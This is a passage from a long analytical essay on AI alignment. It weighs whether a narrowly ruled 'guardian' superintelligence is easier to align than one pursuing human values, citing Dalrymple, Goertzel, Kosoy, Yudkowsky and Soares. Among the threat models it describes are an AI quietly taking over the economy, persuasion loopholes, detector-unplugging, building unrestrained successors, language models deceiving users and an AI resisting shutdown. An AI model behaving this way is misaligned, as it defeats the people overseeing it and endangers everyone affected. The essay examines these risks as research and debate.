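Some critics think these repairs will never end. One commenter on Dalrymple's plan argued that no finite set of prohibitions can secure survival and imagined an AI that gradually takes over the whole economy. It waits until people have forgotten how to run farms and power stations, then stops maintaining them. Everyone dies, although the AI has crossed no boundary. A defender of boundaries replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft, but this helps only if the AI made such a promise. Dalrymple's duty to supply food and water deals with the case more directly, but critics can always look for another case.

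A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* described a loophole in rules that only forbid crossing a person's boundary. Someone who wants to hurt a man called Steve could create minds that Steve would care about and torture them without telling him, and nothing would enter Steve's boundary. The commenter argued more broadly that people can close only the loopholes they can find, so closing loopholes is no use against a hostile machine that is cleverer than they are.

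The hypothesis claims only existential safety, and Steve's case, though horrible, does not threaten humanity's survival. A guardian is also not supposed to be hostile, so it would have no reason to use most loopholes of this kind. But it does search for efficient ways to do its job, and if the most efficient way to prevent rival superintelligences relies on a gap in the list, the search will tend to find that gap. A commenter on the 2022 proposal similarly argued that searching for a plan that satisfies the proof-checker pushes the system doing the search toward weaknesses in the specification.

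Persuasion is one such gap, and Dalrymple calls it a weak point of the concept. Words reach a person through the eyes and ears, the accepted channels for influence, so talking a population into giving up may not count as infiltration. His definition would count "superstimuli" unlike anything in ordinary human life, but he remarks that ordinary advertising is already pretty bad. As one remedy, he suggests forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans. AIs of roughly human ability would inspect each action that such a system proposed and reject any that amounted to a message. This would be a serious limitation for a guardian, which could not warn the laboratory before cutting the power, explain its rule to anyone, or ask whether it had misunderstood.

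The prohibitions also allow economic harm. Dalrymple says that offering someone a bad trade, knowing that they will accept because of an advertisement they have just seen, is "definitely not" a violation. A machine could therefore legally buy most of the world's land. His guarantee of people's previous standard of living would keep the sellers fed and housed. It is less clear what the guarantee would do for a miner who still gets his wages but whose work and town have disappeared. To decide, a guardian would need to know what people value about having a job.

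Dalrymple's general answer is that bright lines have worked before. He thinks laws, which formalise what counts as definitely bad, have greatly reduced bad things, although nobody has ever written down all of human values. This is fair evidence that incomplete lists can be useful. But legislatures amend laws when someone finds a loophole, and judges interpret them in cases the drafters never imagined. A guardian's list would have to work without that help throughout its term, unless its makers could revise it.

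### Dalrymple and Safeguarded AI since 2025

The 2022 proposal grew into Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research. In its first thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifiable "gatekeeper". Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and he stayed on as technical adviser. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the programme changed course because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme cancelled its work on specialised machine learning, moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools for modelling and proof, and chose cybersecurity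 as the first application.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that the pace of progress falsified the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. That hypothesis has no bearing on whether a short list of prohibitions is enough. Ammann's thesis mentions neither the deontic sufficiency hypothesis nor boundaries around persons, but it keeps the idea of limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. The harms are now ones such as a flaw in an operating system or an unstable power grid, where engineers largely agree on what counts as failure. Success would therefore be good evidence for the proof-checking half of Dalrymple's plan, but little evidence either way on whether a short list of prohibitions is enough.

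Dalrymple has changed his mind about much of what made the list attractive. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a written conversation with Gabriel Alfour from early 2026, he says that alignment is "much much easier" than he had thought. He believes that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models learned the concept of goodness itself and stopped merely mirroring human values. He takes goodness to be a natural abstraction, a concept that very different minds would arrive at because it reflects a real pattern. In 2022 he had hoped that boundaries were such an abstraction.

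He has also lost interest in a single guardian. He told Alfour that one dominant AI would be bad and that he does not expect one. In *LLM alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (2026), a dialogue with the pseudonymous interviewer tutor vals, he predicts a mixture of good and dangerous superintelligences, because he no longer thinks anyone can prevent powerful AI from spreading. He puts the remaining risk at 5 to 8 per cent, which he still considers unacceptable, but he now favours letting AI systems improve themselves faster. His 2022 night watchman was meant to optimise a single measure of the state of the world, an approach he now calls "essentially, the root of all evil".

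None of this refutes the hypothesis, since a short list might be enough even if nobody needs one. But if Dalrymple is now right, building a guardian spares its makers less work than he once thought, because the machine would already have learned most of the values that the list was meant to make unnecessary.

Dalrymple's evidence is hard for others to check. He says that talking to the models restored his confidence, and he admits that his 2024 self would have found this very suspicious. Ivan Vendrov, in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, calls Dalrymple's recent writings "quite strange and under-discussed". Alfour objects that the same models regularly lie to him, and that anyone who spends so long with them will come to think as they do. Dalrymple agrees that they often deceive their users. He blames the way developers train them on coding tasks, and he would not put them in charge of critical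 systems without formal verification. A commenter on the dialogue adds that a model may know what good means and not care. The same objection applies to a list of prohibitions, since a guardian could understand every item and still not be inclined to obey.

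## The view that a guardian requires solving the whole problem

A machine given fewer rules must still be made to care about them. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that Goertzel's nanny may be "FAI-complete", so that building it may mean solving every problem that stands in the way of full Friendly AI (FAI). *Fai-Complete*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, defines a problem as FAI-complete if solving it is equivalent to creating Friendly AI. According to Muehlhauser and Salamon, the nanny's makers would still have to state its goals precisely and keep those goals stable while the system changes itself and its picture of the world.

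The term copies *AI-complete*, an older piece of programmers' slang. The dictionary entry for *AI-complete* applies it to problems, such as seeing or using language as well as a human, whose solution presupposes human-level AI. Programmers took "complete" from complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are, where calling a problem complete requires a proof, but they use the word more loosely. The entry cites as evidence that every attempt up to 2003 had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence that vision and language seemed to need. Those failures show that these problems are hard, but not that solving one of them would deliver everything else.

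ChrisHallquist (2012), in *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, wrote that the claim about nannies could mean either that anyone able to build a nanny could also build Friendly AI, or that anyone who has built a nanny has already built Friendly AI. Muehlhauser had said in a reply to the post that the nanny may be FAI-complete and "is thus really full-blown Friendly AI". ChrisHallquist objected that this does not follow, since people able to build something better may not have built it.

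Whether a working guardian counts as Friendly AI is largely a matter of definition. It does by Yudkowsky's definition, but the definition doesn't show how hard a guardian is to build. The claim that a guardian is Friendly AI matters to the choice between the two designs only if it means that anyone able to build a guardian could build a sovereign with little further work. Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, a LessWrong post about Goertzel's essay, attributed roughly this belief to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), but added, "Or am I mistaken?"

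### Stating the goals precisely

One of Goertzel's goals was a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. In the discussion beneath Althaus's post, a commenter called jimrandomh, who saw some merit in the nanny, argued that this clause is much more complex than it looks. Whether people object to an action depends on how it is presented, and the machine can control the presentation. Suppose its plan requires closing every advanced chip factory in the world, which most people would oppose. It can propose closing one ageing plant in a distant country, then another, without a majority ever opposing any single step. Other plans may be too complicated for people to understand well enough to oppose. After decades of good service, most people may trust the machine so completely that they object to nothing, and the clause no longer restrains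 it.

To repair the clause, the makers would have to settle what counts as one action, what a fair description of it includes and how well people must understand it. Another commenter, Will_Newsome, suggested that Goertzel worried less than his critics because he pictured the AI as partly like a person, while the LessWrong writers pictured a computer program. A reasonable person who had promised not to do what most people would oppose wouldn't look for ways to cut the plan into harmless-looking pieces.

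jimrandomh also noticed that two of the nanny's mandates conflict. It has to prevent technologies that threaten its work, and it has to hand the world to a more intelligent AI within two hundred years. But that AI is itself a threatening technology, and people would need to build prototypes of it. Carl Shulman suggested in reply that Goertzel probably meant to forbid only unauthorised research. In that case somebody has to do the authorising, and must be able to tell a prototype of a good successor from a prototype of a bad one.

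These objections are strongest against Goertzel's own list, since a guardian could omit the majority clause or the handover. A commenter called MinibearRex made an argument that would apply to any list. The argument was that anyone who can program specific goals into a smarter-than-human AI has presumably solved the problem of the complexity of value and can state all of human morality explicitly, so aiming at anything less would be "insanely dangerous".

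This argument confuses being able to write a goal down with knowing which goal to write. Someone who can write any tune in musical notation may still not know which tune is best. The makers of a guardian also need to specify only a few goals, and defining a nuclear weapon precisely enough for a machine would not help them define friendship. MinibearRex's argument is stronger against a list like Goertzel's, because a precise definition of "involuntary death" would settle a good deal of medical ethics.

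### When the guardian's picture of the world changes

Even a precise goal can lose its meaning when a machine learns. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers a machine that replaces its ontology, or model of what the world contains, after its makers have defined its goal in terms of the old one. In the paper's example, a machine that knows only classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its unchanged goal no longer refers to anything in its model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the machine must resolve before it can plan.

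The makers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the machine's sensor readings, since the set of possible readings stays the same even if the machine's model of the world changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the readings are only a proxy for what people care about. A guardian whose goal was to detect no forbidden weapons could achieve it by unplugging its detectors.

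He proposes to translate the goal instead. Let U give the value of each state in the old model. If a function φ turns every state x of the new model into a state of the old one, the machine can value x by translating it back:

new value of x = U(φ(x))

If φ spreads x over several old states with different probabilities, the machine takes the average. A program chooses φ and a second function that translates the other way, so that each model, once translated, matches the other as closely as possible in predicting what the machine will see and what each of its actions will do.

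De Blanc tried this on a corridor. The machine's model of the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The corridor turns out to have five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second cell with the old second and the fourth with the old third. It matched the middle cell with the old second and third cells, with a probability of about one half each. The right end therefore gets a value of 1 and every other cell gets 0, which is what nearly anyone would have wanted.

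That goal was easy to translate because the machine can detect the right end. If the goal had been to stay in the left half, the same translation would have given the new middle cell a value of about 0.5, because the structure of the corridor doesn't determine whether the middle belongs to the left half. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

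Some words in a guardian's rules could be much harder to translate. Suppose a guardian protects persons and forbids superintelligences, and in its eightieth year a woman becomes a brain emulation by having her brain scanned and run as software. The emulation runs a thousand times faster than her brain did and makes ten thousand copies of itself, which work together and do ten million years of thinking every year. If "person" means a living human body, the guardian may delete them all. If it means anything that thinks and remembers as a human does, the guardian has to protect ten thousand people who may together be a forbidden superintelligence. Counting each of them as half a person, as the corridor program might, doesn't help, because somebody still has to decide what it is about persons that deserves protection.

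*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of safety proposals, uses an example from Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom to show how even a word like "second" could cause trouble. A machine might have the reasonable-sounding premise that it is no crime to kill someone painlessly for the sake of some other good if that person would die within a microsecond anyway. The premise becomes monstrous if the machine can redefine millennia as seconds. People have never dealt with beings that can reset their own sense of time, so the machine's makers might not notice the difference in meaning until it was too late.

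Some concepts do survive a change of model, and *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee it. Suppose one observer sees X₁ and another sees X₂. In the exact case, a concept Λ meets the conditions if each observer can work it out alone, so that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

and if, for someone who already knows Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. Two worn copies of a novel are an example. Each reader can recover the text, and apart from the text, one copy's creases and stains reveal nothing about the other's. Such a concept does not always exist, and in practice the interesting ones usually meet the conditions only approximately.

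Today, counting the bodies in a room gives the same number of people as counting the separate streams of memory. Emulation would make the two counts differ, so the word "person" could be clear when the guardian starts and become unclear later. "Nuclear explosion" would probably stay clear, which suggests that a guardian is safer if its rules mention only physical things. But its rules can't avoid the word "superintelligence", which is central to its job. A sovereign also needs to know what a person is, because CEV has to establish whose wishes to extrapolate and whether ten thousand copies of someone count once or ten thousand times.

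### Goertzel's ban on self-modification

Goertzel's ban on radical self-modification was meant to keep the nanny's goals stable, and he accepted that it would also prevent the nanny from making itself dramatically more intelligent. He also saw no reason why the nanny would adopt new goals. He argued that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that a machine designed to pursue certain goals would not become greedy on its own.

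That is a fair answer to the fear that the nanny will choose different goals, but jimrandomh pointed to another kind of drift. The machine's goals can stay the same while the world changes, along with the definitions the machine uses to understand it. De Blanc's machine, for example, learns physics without rewriting its goal. The makers can't forbid learning too, because a guardian limited to the science of its first year might not recognise a weapon based on discoveries made decades later. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to make its own discoveries and divide the world into parts that people didn't know existed, much as people once didn't know that they were made of cells.

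The ban may not hold anyway. Goertzel forbids only rapid changes in general intelligence, and slow changes add up. If intelligence could be measured as a number, growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply it by about seven over two hundred years (1.01²⁰⁰ ≈ 7.3). Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that a machine may treat a restriction as an obstacle to its other goals. Even a machine that wanted to stay reluctant to improve itself might build a copy that lacked this reluctance. They think such limits could still help to control less sophisticated systems. jimrandomh also considered a cap on intelligence a good safeguard, but only for a short period of development and testing.

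In 2010, Goertzel proposed another way to keep goals fixed, a design called GOLEM, which Sotala and Yampolskiy describe. The system adopts a change to itself only if it predicts that the change will serve its original goal better. Goertzel argued that it would either keep pursuing that goal or stop acting. Stopping is a safe way for most machines to fail, but a guardian that stops leaves the world without protection, perhaps suddenly. GOLEM also has to judge every change by its original goal, which a machine in an ontological crisis cannot do.

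### Turning a guardian into a sovereign

Sotala, who worked at MIRI, and Yampolskiy knew the argument for FAI-completeness and left the question open. They wrote that the nanny would need precisely specified goals so that it would stop other AIs from taking control and would not itself harm human interests. They found it unclear how much easier these goals would be to define than those of a freer AI. They concluded that the nanny "seems to have promise" but did not include it among the proposals they considered most promising.

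In complexity theory, a standard way to show that one problem is at least as hard as another is a reduction, which is a fast method for turning any solution of the first problem into a solution of the second. For example, nobody knows a fast general way to decide whether a traveller can visit each of n towns once and return home using only the existing roads. If we treat every existing road as one mile long and add an imaginary two-mile road between any two towns that have none, the shortest round trip through all the towns is n miles long exactly when the traveller can manage on the real roads. A fast way to find shortest round trips would therefore also answer the question about real roads, so finding shortest round trips must be at least as hard.

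A similar proof about guardians would start from a working guardian and turn it into a sovereign with little extra work. The fact that a good sovereign would also protect the world from catastrophe shows only that solving the sovereign problem would solve the guardian problem, and the proof needs the reverse. Listing problems that the two designs share, as Muehlhauser and Salamon do, isn't enough either, because building a sovereign could still require solving many problems that building a guardian does not.

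Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* reduces the problem of building Friendly AI to that of building an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. If people can ask the oracle for the code of an AI that always does the right thing, and it answers correctly, they have Friendly AI. The argument doesn't carry over to a guardian, which might do its whole job without knowing what the right thing is or being willing to tell anyone. The one-rule guardian would also have to stop anyone who tried to run the code.

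Reusing the method that produced the guardian is more promising. People who have built a guardian know how to give a superintelligence a goal that it keeps as it learns, and they could use the same method to give one a sovereign's goal. If finding that method is nearly all of the difficulty, the reduction succeeds. Stuart Armstrong took a similar view in the discussion beneath ChrisHallquist's post, where he wrote that the challenge was to get a "survivable super-AI" and that "all the nice stuff" would be easy to add afterwards. *The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL* similarly proposes that every approach to alignment faces the same obstacle, citing the failure of so many different proposals. (RL is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it.) That may be right, but removing the shared obstacle could still leave others that only a sovereign faces.

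The method doesn't supply the sovereign's goal, so the sovereign's makers have to decide whose values count and how to combine them. A guardian's makers have to decide whom it protects, which is hard with emulations, but it can protect people without knowing what they hope for. A sovereign has to deal with people's conflicting hopes. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that there may be several valid ways to extrapolate values, with no objective grounds for choosing between them.

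A sovereign also has to trade one good off against another throughout people's lives. A guardian cannot avoid this entirely, since it may have to shut down computers that also run hospitals. But its makers could set limits, such as a maximum number of deaths that enforcement may cause, without working out how much leisure people would give up for knowledge. People may not have consistent preferences of this kind for a sovereign to discover. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that human desires violate the axioms behind a coherent utility function, and that an addict may desire a drug while also desiring not to desire it.

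A guardian can mostly leave the choice of a long-term future to people, but its own rules may close off some options. If "superintelligence" includes people who have enhanced their minds far enough, the guardian will keep humanity roughly as it is. Otherwise, it may have to let some people become powerful enough to overthrow it. The guardian's makers cannot define the word without taking a position on what humanity may become.

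So the makers of a guardian have to solve the whole problem of instilling a goal and keeping it stable, but only part of the problem of choosing one. Muehlhauser himself gave a reason to think the rest could be very hard. In his reply to ChrisHallquist, he said that nobody may ever make sense of combining and extrapolating human values, because the question may be confused. If so, even a perfect method for instilling goals would not produce a sovereign that follows CEV, but a guardian might still be possible. Aligning a guardian would then not be equivalent to aligning a sovereign, unless the guardian's rules also depended on extrapolated values.

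A guardian might still help people build a sovereign later. Carlsmith argues in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* that solving a limited version of alignment would give people safe superintelligent help with more demanding versions, and Goertzel wanted his two centuries for much the same purpose. This may be a good plan, but it doesn't support the claim of completeness, which requires that people with a guardian need little further work to build a sovereign. If they need two hundred more years of research, then the guardian was much easier to build.

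## The views that the guardian is harder or that the goal hardly matters

If a guardian were FAI-complete, the two designs would be about equally hard to align. Vladimir Nesov, a regular writer on LessWrong, thought the guardian might be harder. In a 2011 comment on Althaus's post about Goertzel's essay, he wrote that the usual arguments about Friendly AI apply about as strongly to a nanny, "but it is additionally asked for a specific wish". People who want Friendly AI will accept any future that is good for humanity, while those who want a nanny also insist on how that future comes about, which rules out some designs that would otherwise be acceptable. For example, a Friendly AI could choose not to watch everyone if it concluded that doing so was a bad idea, but a nanny would have to do it anyway.

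This makes the nanny harder only if it first needs everything that Friendly AI needs. If it needs only part of that, the extra wish may add less work than leaving out the rest avoids. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy avoids this problem by arguing that people's values may be easier to specify than a limit on what a machine does.

### A short description of what someone wants

Kosoy made the argument in the discussion beneath *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022). Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, had written that humanity should first use an AI with limited tasks to get out of danger, and leave "far harder problems" such as CEV for later. Kosoy suspected that CEV might be the easier of the two.

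She compared two instructions. One is to pursue a given agent's utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent wants more. The other is to put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects. The second sounds far more modest, but which side effects count as undesirable depends on a great deal of what people care about. Whether side effects can be defined without the word "undesirable" is disputed. She thought the first instruction was a natural concept with a fairly short mathematical description.

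Kosoy calls people's values a complex accident of evolution. But a short instruction can specify something long, as "copy the text of this novel" does, and she hopes to find an equally short one that specifies what somebody wants.

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, describes a family of formulas that might do this. They rank possible goals by how well an agent's behaviour serves each one, with a penalty for goals that are complicated to state. A simplified version is

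score(U) = log₂(1/p) − K(U)

Here K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the utility function U, and p is the chance that a randomly picked program would do at least as well by U as the agent does, when short programs are more likely to be picked than long ones. The agent's goal is the utility function with the highest score.

Suppose a chess program is 10,000 bits long. Stating the goal of winning at chess takes 1,000 bits, and a random program has a one in 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ chance of playing as well. The goal's score is the 6,000 bits of improbability minus the 1,000 bits needed to state it, or 5,000. The goal of making exactly the moves this program makes scores roughly zero, because a random program has about a one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of achieving it and stating it also takes about 10,000 bits. A rock does nothing, which a very short program can also do, so it scores low for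 every goal.

Readers found problems with the details. A short program can try every possible plan, even if it would need longer than the age of the universe to finish. Such a program would play perfect chess, so p can't be very small, and even a brilliant player may get a low score. Kosoy agreed and said that a realistic formula would have to account for running time.

Another problem bears more directly on a sovereign. Kosoy had conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its utility function, apart from differences too small to matter. In a comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she conceded that this is false as stated. If an agent would never take a certain action, changing the utilities of what would have followed often leaves its behaviour just as good. She proposed some repairs, and another reader found a further counterexample. A sovereign would give people options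 that nobody has ever had, so it would need to know how they value outcomes far beyond those of the choices they make now.

### How PreDCA would find people's values

Kosoy's 2022 proposal for an AI that acts on people's values is called PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. In outline, it works like this:

1. The AI considers many hypotheses about the universe. For each one, it works out which programs are running, including those that run in human brains.
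2. It uses a formula like the one above to decide which of these programs are agents.
3. It picks out its "precursors", the agents that could have prevented it from coming into existence. The lead programmer is one, and so is a dog that could have bitten her on the way to work.
4. It sorts the precursors and keeps the humans. If a hypothesis contains a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, it discards the hypothesis, which probably describes a world that some hostile mind is simulating to fool it.
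5. It infers what the human precursors want and pursues some combination of their goals.

An AI that learns values from people's present behaviour may have a reason to change them, since people with simpler wishes are easier to satisfy. PreDCA removes this reason by counting only programs that were running before the AI existed, so even killing the programmers would not change what they had wanted. A program also determines what a person would do in situations that never arose, which gives the AI more information than a record of what people actually did.

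If PreDCA worked, the makers of a sovereign would never have to write down what counts as harm, while the makers of the one-rule guardian would still have to define "disturbed". This is the clearest case in which the more ambitious machine would be easier to specify.

PreDCA is still a sketch, however. Kosoy's 2023 version, which she renamed Physicalist Superimitation and later Computational Superimitation, has one user, whom the AI recognises because the two can observe each other so closely. Extending it to groups is "left as an exercise to the reader", but this is a very large problem for a sovereign that has to combine the wishes of eight billion people. Kosoy also had no concrete plan for distinguishing humans from other precursors, a step she expected to need knowledge from outside computer science.

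Under the original version of the theory that the AI uses to determine which programs are running, an agent also could not count the running of any program as bad in itself, so it could not object to a simulated mind in agony. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* describes this apparent conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection to the theory. Kosoy has since reported what seems to be a satisfactory solution.

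*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* argues that people have so many systematic biases that even a very capable method might mistake a civilisation's quirks for its values, with awful consequences. For instance, people will often give more to save one child whose photograph they have seen than to save a thousand they haven't. The AI would have to decide whether they value the one child more or are making a mistake, and better mathematics may not remove this difficulty.

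### Whether limits need values anyway

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, took Kosoy's side. He argued that nobody can define limited impact or corrigibility without a lot of information about values, because the definition has to cover which changes people care about and whom the machine should let correct it. He also argued that if people want an AI they can correct, an AI that pursues what people want should let them correct it to some degree. He concluded that values seem both necessary and sufficient, while limits seem to be neither.

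Wentworth warned against relying on the claim of sufficiency without theory and experiments showing how large an error such an AI would still let people fix. The claim of necessity is also weaker than it sounds, since an awful lot of information about values may be much less than all of it. For instance, a guardian can protect people without a theory of what makes a life worth living.

Bensinger replied that limits might need less information about values if the makers could restrict what the machine thinks about, for example to the physical state of five cubic feet of space. Wentworth objected that a machine building nanotechnology inside a one-metre cube, and ignoring everything outside, could give off as much heat as a nuclear bomb. Bensinger agreed that this would be frightening with a maximally intelligent machine. He had in mind one only slightly above human level, perhaps in a sealed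 space in Antarctica, with people watching for dangerous waste. It would be unlikely to outwit them because it would not be thinking about them. He admitted that he did not know what research would make it possible to control a machine's thoughts in this way.

A guardian could not use this kind of safeguard even if it existed, because rivals might appear anywhere and the guardian has to think about the whole world, especially the people in it. Bensinger also wanted to keep the machine's attention inside the cube because otherwise it might build a more intelligent successor. He wished "good luck" to anyone trying to close every loophole in the definition of a successor. The guardian's makers have to close those loopholes, because their rule forbids people to build the same kind of machine. Wentworth's objection is therefore more serious for a guardian than for the limited machines Bensinger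 was defending.

### What is feasible in the time available

Yudkowsky replied to Kosoy that if people had a utility function and knew what it was, nobody would need CEV. A machine that wanted only paperclips, and knew what paperclips were, could easily build another like itself. People, however, can collect examples of what they want only while the AI is too weak to be dangerous, so the examples cover only the choices that a weak AI can offer. For example, they might rate thousands of its decisions about hospital budgets, and a superintelligence that later found a way to merge the minds of a married couple would have to extrapolate from those ratings. No sensor can measure whether it extrapolated correctly, because it could deceive the people who rate its work, or take them apart. Yudkowsky judged this "much, much, much more difficult" than training an AI to be corrigible.

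Kosoy thought that PreDCA answered the worry that an AI would deceive or dismantle people, since it relies only on information about the past. She also denied that incoherent preferences make the problem much worse, because if what someone wants is only roughly definite, the AI needs to find it only roughly. Bensinger disagreed. He argued that a person might be a collection of parts whose wishes have to be reconciled, or might have opinions about how to resolve their own contradictions, and that neither possibility leaves extra room for error. For example, reading the goals out of a cat's brain would be far easier than working out what utopia would be for the cat, which might depend on whether to make the cat more intelligent first.

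In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy compares a person's values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without trouble even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. This is a good answer to people who say that human values do not exist. It is less reassuring about a sovereign, because a small change in the sun's boundary hardly moves its centre of mass, whereas Yudkowsky argues in his fragility thesis that a small change in a goal can ruin the outcome.

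Yudkowsky was also talking about instilling the goal through training, while Kosoy wanted to write it into the AI's design as a precise formula. She acknowledged that if developers built powerful AI with deep learning, they might not know where in the system to put the formula. Today's leading systems use deep learning. She may still be right about which goal is easier to specify, but her argument currently gives developers no way to instil one.

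Bensinger's own reply conceded more to her. He thought that limited AI was probably easier, but allowed that it might be harder than CEV in principle. He still saw no realistic way to have CEV running within a few months or years of the first powerful systems, and humanity would need it by then if nothing else stopped someone from destroying the world. A limited AI was also a gamble, but one that could work on that schedule. (He also thought that a rushed, nearly correct CEV carried a far larger risk of immense suffering than a nearly correct limited AI. Kosoy could imagine ways for that to happen, but thought them unlikely.)

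Yudkowsky had given a similar schedule in September 2021, in a written conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher. He expected that, at best, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a few groups had dangerously capable AI. In that time, he said, one of them would have to use it to stop everyone else from destroying the world, and should choose whichever sufficiently powerful act was easiest to align.

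This is a good reason to prefer a limited AI to a sovereign, but a weaker reason to prefer a guardian. Yudkowsky illustrated how powerful the act would have to be with tiny self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the kind of chip that AI runs on. He added that this was far from the easiest act to align, because the machines would have to operate in the complicated open world. A guardian would have to work there for much longer, and deal with people as well as chips.

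Kosoy's answer to the time pressure was to make a lot of progress on the theory before anyone could build the dangerous systems. In 2023, with most of the work still ahead, she was fairly optimistic that her programme would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether it would arrive in time.

### The strawberry problem

Others think that the choice of goal matters much less than the ability to give an AI any chosen goal. Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with a task that has almost no moral content. An AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells but not their molecules, on a plate and then do nothing else.

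Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, explained in 2022 what each part of the task is for. Nobody can copy a strawberry cell by cell with existing technology, so the AI has to be very capable. If it makes strawberries rather than using its abilities for something else, its makers have shown that they can direct it. If it then stops, it is either corrigible or understands very well what people mean by doing nothing.

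"Nothing else" has to allow some other atoms to move, since the material for the strawberries must come from somewhere. A defender of the problem suggested that the makers could give the AI a room full of equipment, or even a football stadium. The AI would pass if it did the job there without steering the rest of the world.

Even the first part of the instruction is hard to convey. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* covers how to get an AI to bring someone a real strawberry rather than a plastic one. It sets aside side effects, the rest of human values and philosophical doubt about what a strawberry is. People know well enough what they mean by a strawberry, but they still have to get the AI to aim for one.

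Soares argued that training will not solve this. He imagined a team that trains an AI in many games and simulated worlds. The AI learns to pursue goals the team describes in English, and to let certain characters remove it from a game. Then it becomes good at reasoning about things far outside its training. It keeps its new abilities because sound reasoning helps with almost any goal, so many kinds of training reinforce it. Nothing reinforces the team's intended goal as strongly. An AI with some other goal can achieve more of it by staying switched on, so it starts to resist removal.

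Soares cited human evolution as evidence. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and this gave them appetites for food and sex. When their descendants became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms to avoid it. Soares conceded that developers have an advantage over natural selection, because they can foresee the problem and change how they train the system, but he did not think any proposal at the time would be enough.

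In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone will die. Their reason is that developers grow an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody chooses what it will end up wanting. They compare this to human evolution. People evolved a taste for sugar because it provides energy, then invented sweeteners that provide almost none. The argument would also apply to a superintelligence whose makers intended it to enforce one rule and otherwise leave people alone.

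A commenter on Soares's 2022 argument doubted that all goals are equally hard to instil. He thought an AI that makes lots of dogs would be far easier to build than one that solves the strawberry problem. He reasoned that a mind can come to care about dogs, since some people do, but he could not imagine raising a child to care about almost nothing except copying a strawberry. He also expected that whatever led a trained AI to produce its first strawberry would lead it to produce more. Even an AI with good values might fail the test, he argued, because it would have to stand by while nearly two people die every second.

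If he is right, the choice of goal matters, and this may count against a guardian. Many people care about others, but a mind that protects people from rival superintelligences and is indifferent when they die of cancer would be unusual. A guardian at least does not have to stop after a single job. The comparison with people is also limited, because no one has ever held the power of a sovereign, and the conduct of those who came closest is not reassuring.

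### How much the goal could still matter

In the discussion on Arbital, Yudkowsky allowed that going from a cautious genie to a sovereign might add only one per cent to the difficulty, which is the closest he came to saying that the goal hardly matters. If so, choosing a guardian would make alignment only slightly easier, even if its goal is much shorter. A team would have to be able to instil goals to succeed with either design, and once it could, it would find a sovereign almost as easy as a guardian.

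This takes more than the claim that instilling a goal is very hard. The chance of success is roughly

P(success) = P(the makers can instil a goal) × P(they choose a safe goal)

Suppose the makers have a 5 per cent chance of being able to instil a goal, and would choose a safe goal 90 per cent of the time for a guardian but 30 per cent for a sovereign. The guardian then succeeds 4.5 per cent of the time and the sovereign 1.5 per cent. Both will probably fail, but the guardian is three times as likely to work. The choice between them stops mattering only if both goals are about equally easy to get right. If the makers would choose a safe goal 99 per cent of the time for a guardian and 98 per cent for a sovereign, the chances of success are 4.95 and 4.9 per cent. Kosoy's short description of values, if somebody completed it, would be one way to make the two goals about equally easy.

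Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares thought that the goal hardly mattered. Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that a sovereign was much harder to align than a guardian. Soares thought that aiming an AI at anything was harder than deciding where to aim it. But he considered CEV too difficult for humanity's first such system and recommended simple, limited goals.

A limited goal can also be easier to instil, because it lets the AI avoid dangerous thinking. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he expected "98%" of the first workable solution to be keeping the AI from thinking about topics it does not absolutely need. A guardian gets little of this benefit, because it has to think about most of the dangerous topics to enforce its ban.

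## What leaving values out costs: the mathematical models

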